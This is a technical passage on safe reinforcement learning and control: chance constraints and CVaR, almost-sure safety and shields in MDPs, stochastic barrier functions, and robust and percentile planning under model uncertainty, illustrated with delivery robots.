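Supporters of zero violation reply that a chance constraint ignores how bad a violation is. Suppose a robot can take either of two routes, each with a violation in 1% of runs. On the first it scrapes a wall, causing 1 unit of damage, and on the second it falls down the stairs, causing 1,000. Both routes satisfy a chance constraint at 1%. A controller could even make a violation worse to save a little time, because further damage after a violation doesn't affect whether the constraint is met.

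One response is to set a separate limit for each level of harm, such as 1% for a scrape and one in a million for a fall. Another is to use a tail-risk measure. The most common is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share $\varepsilon$ of runs:

$$\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \min_t \Big\{\, t + \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} E[\max(C - t,\, 0)] \,\Big\}.$$

For the worst 5% of runs, CVaR is 0.2 on the first route and 200 on the second, so a limit of 1 allows the scrape and excludes the fall. Keeping CVaR within $d$ also keeps the probability of a cost above $d$ within $\varepsilon$, so the chance constraint still holds. With $\varepsilon = 1$, CVaR is the average cost over all runs. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, CVaR approaches the highest cost that can occur, and a limit on CVaR becomes an almost-sure constraint on total cost.

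CVaR still averages within the tail. If the robot fell in only one run in 10,000, the worst 5% of runs would have an average cost of 2, and a limit of 3 would permit the route. CVaR is also harder to use than a chance constraint. Mestres and colleagues consider CVaR-based controllers quite conservative in practice and tractable only for a small class of dynamics and safety constraints.

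## When safety with probability one is possible and when it is not

A designer can require safety with probability one only if some policy achieves it. In a finite MDP, a short algorithm finds every state from which such a policy exists. When the states are continuous, whether such a policy exists depends mainly on whether the noise is bounded and how strongly the controller can counteract it.

### Deleting actions and states

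The designer marks the unsafe states. The algorithm then deletes every action that has a positive probability of leading to an unsafe or deleted state, deletes every state that has no actions left, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

In the following example, a robot carries medicine from a dock to a ward. It must cross a hall and a landing, where it can slide onto a ledge above the stairs. A fall is the only unsafe state.

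| State | Action | Possible next states | Deleted in round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | Charge | Dock | Never |
| Dock | Leave | Hall | Never |
| Hall | Return | Dock | Never |
| Hall | Cross | Landing | 3 |
| Landing | Carry on | Ward (99%), ledge (1%) | 2 |
| Landing | Turn back | Hall (98%), ledge (2%) | 2 |
| Ledge | Reverse | Landing (99.9%), fall (0.1%) | 1 |
| Ledge | Wait | Ledge (99.9%), fall (0.1%) | 1 |
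| Ward | Stay | Ward | Never |
| Ward | Go back | Landing | 3 |

In round 1, the algorithm deletes both actions on the ledge and then the ledge itself, because each action can end in a fall. In round 2, it deletes the landing, because both actions there can put the robot on the ledge. In round 3, it deletes the moves that lead to the landing, leaving the dock, the hall and the ward.

The robot can now drive between the dock and the hall, or stay in the ward if it starts there, but it can never make a delivery. If it made deliveries and reversed whenever it slid onto the ledge, it would fall on about one trip in 99,000.

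Like any almost-sure constraint, this one depends only on each transition's support, the set of outcomes with positive probability. If a rail made a fall impossible, the algorithm would delete nothing.

The algorithm keeps exactly the states from which the robot can avoid falling with probability one. Every action that remains leads only to states that remain, so a robot that uses only those actions never falls. To show that no deleted state is safe, let $p$ be the smallest positive transition probability in the model. From a state deleted in round 1, every action causes a fall at the next step with probability at least $p$. From a state deleted in round 2, every action leads with probability at least $p$ to a fall or to a state deleted in round 1, so the robot falls within two steps with probability at least $p^2$. By the same argument, under any policy, a robot that starts from a state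 deleted in round $k$ falls within $k$ steps with probability at least $p^k$. Randomising or remembering the past does not help, because the bound holds for every action.

For a mission of $H$ steps, the designer needs at most $H$ rounds. In a two-step mission that starts in the hall, the robot can cross the landing and continue, because at worst it ends on the ledge.

A designer can enforce safety with a shield, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, explain that a classical shield guarantees that the agent never reaches a bad state from a safe start, and that it never interferes with an agent that is already safe with probability one. They add that absolute safety is often unattainable, and that a classical shield may block most actions.

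### All or nothing in a finite model

Suppose a model has $n$ safe states and the algorithm deletes all of them. It deletes at least one per round, so it finishes within $n$ rounds. Therefore, from any of these states, every policy causes a violation within the next $n$ steps with probability at least $p^n$. The probability of avoiding a violation for $Kn$ steps is at most $(1-p^n)^K$, which tends to zero as $K$ grows.

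In a finite MDP, therefore, either some state allows safety with probability one, or permanent safety has probability zero from every state under every policy. When safe states remain, a deleted state can still have a probability of permanent safety strictly between zero and one. For example, from the landing, the robot can reach the ward and stay there permanently with a probability of about 99.999%, but no policy makes this certain.

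With infinitely many states, the argument can fail. For example, a machine might break down with probability 1/2 in its first hour, 1/4 in its second if it is still running, 1/8 in its third if it is still running, and so on. A new machine has about a 29% chance of running forever, and one that has already run for ten hours has about a 99.9% chance, but the machine is not certain to run forever at any age. Its age can take infinitely many values and the breakdown probability halves every hour, so the model has no smallest positive probability $p$.

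The algorithm may also never finish. *Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains* (Janak and Açıkmeşe, 2019) describes the general version for systems without a choice of action. In each round, the algorithm keeps only the starting points that remain in the safe set for one more step. If a system doubles its position at every step and the safe set is $|x| \le 1$, each round halves the remaining interval, and only the point 0 is never removed. A designer who stops after ten rounds has the interval $|x| \le 1/1024$, which guarantees safety for only ten steps.

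Janak and Açıkmeşe prove that the procedure finishes for a class of Markov chains with limits on the probability of being in each state. They apply it to a swarm whose density in each region must stay below a limit. Such a limit constrains the swarm's distribution, so it does not keep any single member out of a region.

### Why deletion does not extend to a positive tolerance

*Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) defines a safe set that depends on a tolerance $\alpha$. For each state, the designer computes the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching an unsafe state, and keeps the state if that probability is at most $\alpha$. From any other state, no policy is safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$. In the delivery example, the lowest probability is about 0.001% on the landing and 0.1% on the ledge, so a tolerance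 of 0.01% keeps the landing and excludes the ledge.

A mission may start anywhere in the set, but staying inside it is not enough to keep a robot safe. A robot that repeatedly crosses the landing risks falling each time, and after 99,000 trips the chance that it has fallen is about 63%.

Heck and colleagues prove that when some probability of failure is tolerated, a shield cannot always have both properties of a classical one, which keeps every agent safe and does not restrict agents that are already safe. In their example, chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a safe action and an action that always leads to failure, and the tolerance is 50%. An agent that takes the unsafe action in only one of the states is within the tolerance, whichever state it is. A shield that does not restrict such agents must allow the unsafe action in both states,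 but then an agent that takes it in both always fails. The shield's decision can depend only on the state the agent has reached, not on what the agent would have done in the other.

If the designer only wants the highest possible probability of safety, the algorithm can delete far fewer actions. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) removes only actions that are certain to lead to the bad state, and the delivery example has none.

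### Gaussian and uniform noise

A controller can lack a probability-one policy even if it can move the system anywhere it likes. In their 2024 paper, Cosner and colleagues use the system

$$x_{k+1} = u_k + d_k, \qquad \text{safe set } |x| < 1,$$

where the controller picks any number $u_k$ and the disturbance $d_k$ is standard normal noise. The old position does not affect the new one, so past mistakes do no lasting harm. The controller's only difficulty is that it has to choose $u_k$ before it sees $d_k$.

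The best choice is $u_k = 0$, because an interval of fixed length contains the most probability under a normal curve when it is centred on the mean. The system then stays safe for one step with probability 0.683. Every step is the same, so it stays safe for ten steps with probability $0.683^{10}$, or about 2%. Normal noise can take any value, so no choice of $u_k$ makes a step certain to be safe, and a zero-violation constraint is infeasible even for a horizon of one.

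Now let the noise be uniform on $[-a, a]$. If $a$ is below 1, choosing $u_k = 0$ keeps the system safe forever. If $a = 1.01$, the noise covers an interval of length 2.02 and the safe set has length 2, so the chance of staying safe for one step is at most $2/2.02$, or about 99%. Over 1,000 steps, this bound falls to about 0.005%.

| Noise | Survives 1 step | Survives 10 steps | Survives 1,000 steps | Zero violation feasible? |
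|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 68.3% | 2.2% | Below $10^{-165}$ | No |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.2 | 99.99994% | 99.9994% | 99.94% | No |
| Uniform, $a = 0.99$ | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Uniform, $a = 1.01$ | 99.0% | 90.5% | 0.005% | No |

With a 2% change in the range of the uniform noise, the system goes from permanently safe to almost certain to fail within 1,000 steps. But the system violates the almost-sure constraint under both the uniform noise with $a = 1.01$ and the normal noise with standard deviation 0.2, although it nearly always fails within 1,000 steps under the first and nearly always survives them under the second.

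With a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit lies ten standard deviations away. A system that takes a thousand steps a second would then run for about two trillion years on average before its first violation, but the almost-sure problem would still have no feasible policy. It is infeasible only because of the far tail of the normal distribution, and cutting the tail off at nine standard deviations would make it feasible. Designers usually choose normal noise because it fits ordinary errors and is easy to work with, and no realistic amount of data could confirm its shape at ten standard deviations.

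In the borderline case $a = 1$, the system meets the probability-one requirement but not the worst-case one, although the two usually agree. It stays within $|x| < 1$ with probability one because the noise equals exactly 1 or −1 with probability zero. A disturbance of exactly 1 or −1 would take it out, so it does not stay there for every disturbance in $[-1, 1]$. If the constraint is $|x| \le 1$ instead, the system meets both requirements.

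### A floor on the exit probability

The normal example is a case of a general rule. If every action in every safe state has probability at least $\eta > 0$ of leading out of the safe set at the next step, then no policy keeps the state in the safe set for $K$ steps with probability greater than $(1-\eta)^K$.

To prove this, let $p_k$ be the probability that a run is still safe after $k$ steps. Whatever has happened so far and whatever the policy does next, a run that is still safe survives the next step with probability at most $1-\eta$. Averaging over all the runs that have survived gives

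$$p_{k+1} \le (1-\eta)\,p_k.$$

Since $p_0 = 1$, we have $p_K \le (1-\eta)^K$. The bound tends to zero, so every policy eventually fails with probability one. Mestres and colleagues used the same calculation in reverse, deriving a minimum probability of survival from an upper limit on the risk at each step.

The rule also limits mission length under a chance constraint. If $\eta$ is one in a million, a designer who tolerates a 1% mission risk can plan for at most about 10,050 steps. After 4.7 million steps, the chance of survival is below 1%.

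A positive floor on the probability of failure over several steps also implies eventual failure with probability one. Suppose the next position is $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + d_k$, the safe set is $|x| \le 1$, the controller can push by at most 0.05 per step, and the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. In the middle of the safe set, the risk of leaving at the next step is zero, so there is no positive one-step floor. But with probability 1/8 the noise is at least 0.075, which moves the system at least 0.025 to the right even if the controller pushes left with full force. After 81 such disturbances in a row, the system has left the safe set, wherever in the set it started. From any safe state, every policy therefore fails within 81 steps with probability at least $8^{-81}$, so it eventually fails with probability one.

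This floor is about $10^{-73}$, so the argument proves that the system must fail but gives no useful estimate of when. If the controller could push by 0.1, it could return the system to 0 at every step from anywhere within 0.1 of the centre, and the system would stay within that range forever. In this example, permanent safety requires a controller at least as strong as the largest disturbance.

The rule does not apply everywhere:

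- The noise may vanish at a rest point. If random pushes act only on a moving robot, a parked robot is safe forever, and so no floor covers every state and action.
- The safe set may be unbounded. The robot in the previous section that moved away from a wall by 1 cm per step had a chance of at most $e^{-10}$ of ever reaching it, because its risk fell as it got further away.
- The horizon may be short. A robot that starts a metre from an edge and moves by at most 1 cm per step cannot cross the edge in 100 steps, even if it would eventually do so on a longer mission.

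### Permanent safety and robust invariant sets

A theorem in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) extends the all-or-nothing result to continuous states. It applies to a system $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, d_k)$ with no control input, though $f$ may include a fixed controller. A set $S$ of safe states is robust invariant if $f(x,d)$ lies in $S$ for every $x$ in $S$ and every possible disturbance $d$. The theorem states that a nonempty, compact robust invariant set exists if and only if the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from at least one state.

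The theorem requires the function $f$ to be continuous. The safe set and the set of disturbances must be compact, which here means that they are bounded and include their boundaries. The disturbances must be drawn independently from one distribution with full support, meaning that every neighbourhood of every disturbance in the set has positive probability.

One direction holds because a system that starts in a robust invariant set never leaves it. For the other direction, let $V(x)$ be the probability that a system starting at $x$ stays safe forever.

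1. Because $f$ is continuous and the safe set is compact, $V$ reaches its highest value $m$ at some safe state. By assumption, $m$ is positive.
2. Let $S$ be the set of all states where $V = m$. From a state in $S$, the average of $V$ over the next state must also equal $m$. No next state has a value above $m$, so the average can equal $m$ only if the next state lies in $S$ with probability one.
3. The same is true at every later step. A system that starts in $S$ therefore stays in $S$ forever with probability one, which means that $m = 1$.
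4. Suppose some disturbance $d_0$ could take the system from a state in $S$ to a point outside it. Since $S$ includes its boundary and $f$ is continuous, all disturbances close enough to $d_0$ would also take the system out. By full support, these have positive probability, which contradicts step 3. So $S$ is robust invariant.

Wu and colleagues note that Tkachev and Abate proved the almost-sure version in 2014. When the disturbances have full support, safety with probability one means safety for every disturbance. The designer can then look for a robust invariant set knowing only the dynamics and the range of the disturbances, not their probabilities. As in the finite case, if no such set exists, permanent safety has probability zero from every state.

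If the safe set is not compact, a system can stay safe with positive probability, or even probability one, without having a robust invariant set. In the borderline case above, with uniform noise on $[-1,1]$ and the safe set $|x|<1$, the system is safe with probability one but has no robust invariant set, because the safe set leaves out its boundary. A safe set can also fail to be compact because it is unbounded. For example, a robot that moves away from a wall by anything between −1 and 3 cm per step has a positive chance of never reaching it. But enough steps of −1 cm would take it to the wall from any starting point, so it has no robust invariant set either.

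The theorem also leaves open what happens from a particular starting state. In one of their examples, a two-dimensional system has to stay within distance 1 of the origin, and each step multiplies its distance $r$ by

$$\big|\,0.5 + (0.4 + r^2)\,d\,\big|, \qquad -1 \le d \le 1.$$

At the origin, the noise has no effect. The largest possible factor is $0.9 + r^2$, which is at most 1 when $r^2 \le 0.1$. The disc with $r^2 \le 0.1$ is therefore robust invariant, and it covers a tenth of the safe set. Outside this disc, repeated disturbances near 1 would carry the system outwards until it left the safe set, so safety is never certain from there.

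Such disturbances are extremely rare, however. The distribution in the example has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the system usually moves about halfway to the origin at each step. At $r = 0.45$, it moves outwards only if $d$ exceeds 0.83, almost twelve standard deviations above the mean. Wu and colleagues use samples of the noise to certify that a system starting there has at least a 94% probability of staying safe forever, and the true probability must be far closer to 100%. An almost-sure constraint would still exclude that starting point, along with 90% of the safe set.

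A second, less extreme example is a model of two interacting species. Of three simulated runs with the same starting state but different disturbances, some stay in the safe set and some leave it.

The theorem applies to a system with no control input, so it can only be applied to one controller at a time. A robot with no robust invariant set under its current controller might have one under a different controller, as in the example where the controller needed to push by 0.1 instead of 0.05. The deletion algorithm for finite MDPs accounts for every policy at once.

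### A mistaken guarantee in continuous time

A continuous-time controller can react at every instant, so it might seem able to cancel noise before the noise does any harm. Clark (2020) claimed a guarantee of this kind in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*. His model's noise comes from Brownian motion, a random path $W_t$ whose change over any period of length $t$ is normal with variance $t$ and independent of the past.

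As in the previous section, $h$ measures how much room is left, and the system is safe while $h \ge 0$. Its change over a short time can be written as

$$dh = \mu\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t,$$

where the drift $\mu$ is the average rate of change and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. Clark called $h$ a zero-barrier function if, whenever $h > 0$, the controller has an action that gives $\mu \ge -h$. This lets the system approach the boundary, but on average more and more slowly. His theorem stated that a controller that always satisfies the condition keeps the system safe for all time with probability one.

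*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) disproves Clark's theorem with a simple example. Let the system be Brownian motion with no control, and let $h(x) = x$, so that the safe set is $x \ge 0$. The drift is zero, which is greater than $-h$ whenever $h$ is positive, so the condition holds. But Brownian motion that starts at 0 is negative with probability 1/2 at any later time. If it starts at 1, it reaches zero within one unit of time with probability about 32%, within 100 units with probability about 92%, and eventually with probability one.

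The condition limits only the average movement of $h$. In discrete time, Cosner and colleagues used a similar condition on the average to bound the exit probability over a finite horizon, but it did not guarantee safety with probability one. The paper by So and colleagues lists five later papers that relied on the almost-sure guarantee.

### Where the proof fails

Clark's proof divides time at the moments when $h$ crosses a small level $\theta$. It uses induction to show that $h$ stays above a comparison process on each successive interval. Each step is valid, but the proof works only if these intervals cover all of time, which they do not for Brownian motion.

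Once a Brownian path reaches $\theta$, it crosses that level infinitely often in any period afterwards, however short. At any time $\tau$ after reaching $\theta$, the path is below $\theta$ with probability 1/2, so the chance that it drops below $\theta$ within time $\tau$ is at least 1/2. This holds for every $\tau$, however small, so the path drops below $\theta$ immediately with probability at least 1/2. By Blumenthal's 0–1 law, an event that depends only on an arbitrarily short initial piece of the path has probability 0 or 1, so this probability must be 1. The same reasoning applies to the next upward crossing and to all later ones.

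All crossing times after the start are therefore equal, so the induction goes through infinitely many intervals of length zero and never gets past the time when $h$ first reaches $\theta$.

Clark's paper also used this induction for a reciprocal barrier function $B$, which goes to infinity as the system approaches the boundary. So and colleagues could neither repair the induction for that case nor find a counterexample, but they proved the safety guarantee for $B$ another way. They bounded $B$ from above by a process with a limited average growth rate, then showed that this process is unlikely to exceed a high level $K$ in any fixed time. The probability of exceeding $K$ tends to zero as $K$ grows, so $B$ never becomes infinite and the system never reaches the boundary.

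Taking $B = 1/h$ turns this result into a corrected condition on $h$. By Itô's formula, the chain rule for processes driven by Brownian motion, the drift of $1/h$ is

$$-\frac{\mu}{h^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{h^3}.$$

The second term is there because $1/h$ is curved. A random move towards the boundary raises $1/h$ by more than an equal move away lowers it, so noise alone makes $1/h$ grow on average. The reciprocal condition requires this drift to be at most $\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Multiplying by $h^2$ and rearranging gives

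$$\mu \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma^2}{h} - h^2\,\alpha(h).$$

Clark's original condition allowed the drift to be slightly negative near the boundary. The corrected condition requires the drift away from the boundary to grow without limit as $h$ approaches zero, unless the noise fades there.

### How fast the push must grow

An unlimited push is enough only if it grows fast enough. In the case studied by So and colleagues, $\mu/\sigma^2 = \gamma/h^p$ for positive constants $\gamma$ and $p$. With constant noise, the outcomes are as follows.

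| Drift divided by $\sigma^2$ | Does $h$ reach zero? | Does $h$ come arbitrarily close to zero? |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma/h^p$ with $p < 1$ | With positive probability | With positive probability |
| $\gamma/h$ with $\gamma < 1/2$ | With probability one | With probability one |
| $\gamma/h$ with $\gamma = 1/2$ | Never | With probability one |
| $\gamma/h$ with $\gamma > 1/2$ | Never | Never |
| $\gamma/h^p$ with $p > 1$ | Never | With probability one |

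A drift of $1/\sqrt{h}$, for example, becomes infinite at the boundary, but the system can still reach it. The threshold for preventing this is a drift of $\sigma^2/(2h)$. The corrected condition requires a drift of about $\sigma^2/h$ near the boundary, which is twice the threshold.

The table differs from the paper's Lemma 12, which states that when $\gamma = 1/2$ or $p > 1$, each run stays above some positive distance from zero. The paper's own test for such processes contradicts this. The test uses a scale function $s$, which gives the probability that a process starting at $h_0$ falls to a level $\varepsilon$ before it rises to a level $R$:

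$$\frac{s(R) - s(h_0)}{s(R) - s(\varepsilon)}.$$

For $\gamma = 1/2$, the scale function is $\ln h$, so a robot that starts 10 cm from an edge comes within 1 mm of it before getting a metre away with probability $\ln 10/\ln 1000$, or one in three. This probability tends to zero as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero with $R$ fixed, so the robot never reaches the edge. It tends to one as $R$ grows with $\varepsilon$ fixed, so the robot eventually comes within any given distance of the edge. The same happens for $p > 1$, because far from the edge $1/h^p$ is smaller than $1/h$, and the push is too weak to keep the robot from returning.

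The lemma's claim that the process never reaches zero is still correct in both cases, so the error does not affect safety in the model. But it matters for a real robot, whose motors have a top speed. Suppose the noise has strength $\sigma = 0.1$ metres per square root of a second, and the robot's top speed is 1 m/s. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the required speed is $0.005/h$, which exceeds 1 m/s within 5 mm of the edge, and the robot is certain to get that close eventually. With $\gamma = 1$, the required speed exceeds 1 m/s within 1 cm of the edge. In open space, a robot that starts 10 cm away gets that close with probability 10%. In a room with edges on all sides, it is certain to do so eventually, because it keeps coming back.

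Closer to the edge, no limited speed is enough to guarantee safety. Over a short time $t$, the noise moves the robot by about $0.1\sqrt{t}$ metres and the motors move it by at most $t$ metres. After a hundredth of a second, the two distances are equal, at 1 cm. After a thousandth, the noise has moved the robot by about 3 mm and the motors by at most 1 mm. The shorter the time, the more the noise dominates, so if the robot is close enough to the edge, the noise can always push it across before the motors can prevent it.

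The resulting risk can still be tiny. A robot that starts 10 cm from the edge in open space and always drives away at 1 m/s reaches the edge with probability $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion. It violates an almost-sure constraint but meets almost any chance constraint.

If the noise fades near the boundary, the motors can supply the push needed to guarantee safety. When the noise strength is proportional to $h$, as it might be for a robot that slows down near an edge and slips less at low speed, $\sigma^2/h$ goes to zero with $h$, so the required push is small near the edge.

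Real controllers also sense and act only at intervals, whereas continuous-time guarantees generally need controllers with "functionally infinite bandwidth", as Cosner and colleagues point out. If the robot updates its command 100 times a second, the noise between updates is normal with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the robot cannot respond to it until the next update. If the safe set is bounded, the probability of leaving it by the next update is then above some fixed positive number for every state and command, so even a robot with unlimited speed eventually leaves.

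## What planning for the worst case costs in performance and in feasible policies

A larger uncertainty set is more likely to contain the true model, so a cautious designer may want to make it as large as possible. Suppose the designer enlarges the set from $U$ to $U'$, so that $U'$ contains every model in $U$ and some others. As before, $R_U(\pi)$ is the lowest expected reward of policy $\pi$ under any model in $U$, and $C_U(\pi)$ is its highest expected constraint cost. For every policy,

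$$R_{U'}(\pi) \le R_U(\pi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad C_{U'}(\pi) \ge C_U(\pi),$$

because adding models cannot raise a minimum or lower a maximum. By the second inequality, every policy that is feasible for $U'$ is also feasible for $U$. Enlarging the set can therefore remove feasible policies but never add any. The best guaranteed reward can only fall or stay the same, because the designer chooses from fewer policies and none of them guarantees more than before.

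### Two routes and a growing margin of error

The inequalities do not say how fast the reward falls. Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. Route A earns 10 per trip and has an estimated collision probability of 0.02. Route B earns 6 and has an estimated collision probability of 0.005. Each estimate may be wrong by up to $r$ in either direction, and the expected share of trips that end in a collision must not exceed 0.03. If the robot takes route A on a share $x$ of its trips, the worst-case share of collisions is

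$$x(0.02 + r) + (1-x)(0.005 + r) \;=\; 0.005 + 0.015x + r.$$

This stays within the limit if $x \le (0.025 - r)/0.015$.

| Margin of error $r$ | Largest share of trips by A | Return per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.015 | 67% | 8.67 |
| 0.02 | 33% | 7.33 |
| 0.025 | 0% | 6 |
| Above 0.025 | No trips allowed | 0 |

A margin of up to 0.01 doesn't reduce the reward, because the estimate for route A is 0.01 below the limit. Each additional 0.001 of margin reduces the reward by about 0.27 per trip. Above 0.025, even route B alone could break the limit, so the robot has to stay put and gets no reward. If it must make the trip, no policy is feasible.

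The sudden drop from 6 to 0 occurs because the limit is on collisions per trip. If the designer instead limited collisions to 3% of days, days without a trip would bring down the average. With $r = 0.02$, the robot could take route A on 75% of days and stay put on the others, for a return of 7.5 per day. Under this limit, some trips would be feasible however large $r$ was, but route A would be just as dangerous on the days the robot used it.

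### Why rectangular sets exaggerate

The calculation assumes that both estimates are wrong by the full margin in the bad direction. If the designer measured the two routes separately, it may be reasonable to assume that at most one estimate is wrong. The worst-case share of collisions is then $0.005 + 0.015x + r\max(x, 1-x)$. With $r = 0.02$, the robot can take route A on 71% of trips and earn 8.86 per trip instead of 7.33. It can keep making trips until $r$ reaches 0.035, because dividing the trips between the routes limits the effect of a single wrong estimate.

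A rectangular set cannot represent this assumption because it contains every combination of errors. The exaggeration can be extreme in a large model. If each of 100 estimates has an independent 5% chance of taking its worst value, the probability that all of them do is about $10^{-130}$, yet a planner with a rectangular set prepares for that case.

An example from Grand-Clément shows how much the shape of the set can matter. A system has two states and moves to the first with probability $p$ at every step, whatever the agent does. The agent bets on whether the state will change. A bet on no change pays 0 if right and −1 if wrong, while a bet on a change pays 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The designer knows only that $p$ lies between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent can guarantee the following returns.

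| Assumption about $p$ | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| It can differ for each state and each bet | −10 |
| It can differ between states but not between bets | −3.33 |
| It is the same throughout the run | At least −2.66 |

Under the first assumption, every bet can lose. Under the second, the agent bets on no change with probability 2/3 and loses 1/3 per step on average, whatever $p$ is. Under the third, it does the same for two steps, then uses the state it reached after the first step as a clue to $p$. From then on, its expected loss is at most 1/4 per step. This clue helps only because $p$ cannot change. Remembering the past does not improve the guarantee against a rectangular set.

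Coupling the errors makes planning less conservative only if it excludes combinations of errors that would hurt the agent. Suppose one unknown slip probability applies to every stretch of floor, and slipping is bad everywhere. The worst model in both the true set and the larger rectangular set then has the highest slip probability throughout, so coupling does not help. Grand-Clément describes a class of coupled sets in which each transition distribution is a fixed mixture of a few uncertain ones. If rewards do not depend on the next state, every stationary policy has the same worst-case return over such a set as over the rectangular set that contains it.

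### Limits on how many estimates can be wrong

Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, let the designer choose how many errors to guard against. Their method applies to linear constraints with $n$ uncertain coefficients. The constraint must hold if up to $\Gamma$ coefficients take their worst values and the others equal their estimates. Setting $\Gamma = 0$ ignores uncertainty, and $\Gamma = n$ gives the full worst case. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the constraint fails with probability at most

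$$e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}.$$

With $n = 100$ and $\Gamma = 30$, this is $e^{-4.5}$, so a designer who guards against 30 errors instead of 100 accepts a risk of about 1.1%.

The proof is short when all the errors have the same maximum size. Let the errors be $e_1, \dots, e_n$, each between −1 and 1. Guarding against $\Gamma$ of them leaves room for a total error of $\Gamma$. For any $\theta > 0$, Markov's inequality gives

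$$P\Big(\sum_i e_i \ge \Gamma\Big) \;\le\; e^{-\theta\Gamma} \prod_i E\big[e^{\theta e_i}\big] \;\le\; e^{-\theta\Gamma + n\theta^2/2},$$

and choosing $\theta = \Gamma/n$ gives the bound. The errors partly cancel. If each error is 1 or −1 with equal probability, their total exceeds 30 with a probability of only about 0.09%.

The saving depends on having many errors. For a 1% risk, $\Gamma$ has to be about $3\sqrt{n}$. This is 3% of the errors when $n = 10{,}000$, but nearly all of them when $n = 10$. For the two-route robot, the formula gives no saving.

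In an MDP, an error in one state also changes which states the agent visits later, so errors do not simply add up. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, therefore limit the number of states whose parameters differ from the nominal model to $D$. Suppose the states deviate independently, and let $\mu$ be the expected number of deviations. With $L = \ln(1/\delta)$, the number of deviations is at most

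$$\mu + \frac{L}{3}\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{18\mu}{L}}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 100 states that each deviate with probability 5%, the bound is 13.5 for $\delta = 1\%$, so the designer can set $D = 13$.

The difficulty of the planning problem depends on when the deviations are chosen. Mannor and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard if the deviations are fixed before the run and the agent cannot observe them, even when each state's parameters can vary only along a line segment. The problem is tractable if only the rewards are uncertain.

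In their adaptive version, an imaginary opponent chooses the deviations during the run, and the agent learns of each one after it happens. The planner adds the number of remaining deviations, $d$, to the state, much as Sauté RL adds the remaining safety budget. Let $q_t^M(s,a,d)$ be the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state under model $M$, when $d$ deviations remain. Working backwards from the last step, the planner computes

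$$v_t(s,d) \;=\; \max_a \min\Big\{\, q_t^{\text{nominal}}(s,a,d),\;\; \min_{M \in U_s} q_t^M(s,a,d-1) \Big\}.$$

The first term applies if the opponent saves its deviations, and the second applies if it uses one. When $d = 0$, only the first term remains.

This gives the correct value for the earlier corridor with one wet stretch. The robot crosses a dry stretch with certainty and a wet one with probability 0.8, and earns 10 at the end. With $D = 1$, the second stretch is worth 8 if the opponent can still wet it and 10 otherwise. At the first stretch, the opponent can save its deviation, which leaves the robot with 8, or use it, which leaves $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. The value is therefore 8, whereas the rectangular calculation gave 6.4.

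Grand-Clément questions whether an agent that sees only states could know which probabilities produced them. Mannor and colleagues are thinking of easily recognised events, such as a storm on a helicopter's route or a market crash. Their adaptive version counts deviations by step rather than by state, so a permanently slippery stretch uses up one of the allowed deviations each time the robot crosses it. This version therefore suits temporary disturbances better than lasting errors in the estimates.

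The adaptive version was tested on a simulated shop over 100 days. The shop usually has about ten customers a day, but on rare rush days it has 20. It can hold at most 20 items. Storing $n$ items costs $2n^2$, and failing to serve $n$ customers costs $7n^2$. Stocking 20 items instead of 10 therefore adds 600 to the day's storage costs. On a rush day, the extra stock avoids the cost of 700 for failing to serve ten customers and brings in another 500 in sales, but on most other days it stays unsold.

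When $D$ was near the expected number of rushes, the policy performed about as well as the best policy for a planner who knew how often rushes occurred. Planning for no rushes or for one every day gave worse results. The shop had no safety constraint, so the experiment measures the effect on reward but not on feasibility.

### Percentile criteria

A designer who can assign probabilities to the models may not need the guarantee to hold for all of them. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, use a percentile criterion, which maximises the return that a policy achieves with a chosen level of confidence:

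$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_M\big(E_{\pi,M}[\text{return}] \ge y\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

The outer probability is over the designer's uncertainty about the model $M$, while the expectation inside it averages over runs.

A designer can apply the same idea to a constraint. In the two-route example, let $r = 0.02$ and suppose the two errors are independent and uniform over their ranges. The robot must keep its expected share of collisions at or below 3% with a given level of confidence.

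| Required confidence | Share of trips by A | Return per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 10 |
| 90% | 81% | 9.22 |
| 99% | 52% | 8.09 |
| 100% | 33% | 7.33 |

The last row is the worst-case policy, so requiring 99% confidence instead of 100% raises the return by about 0.76. But it leaves a 1% chance that the policy breaks the limit for as long as the robot uses it, because the collision probabilities do not change from trip to trip.

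A rectangular set that contains the true model with 90% probability also gives a 90% guarantee, but it usually reduces performance more than the percentile criterion does. In this example, the designer could reduce the upper margin on both estimates to about 0.018. The robot could then take route A on 47% of trips and earn 7.88, compared with 9.22 under the percentile criterion. The rectangular set excludes the same 10% of models for every policy, whereas under the percentile criterion the designer can choose the mixture of routes first and then exclude only the models in which that mixture breaks the limit.

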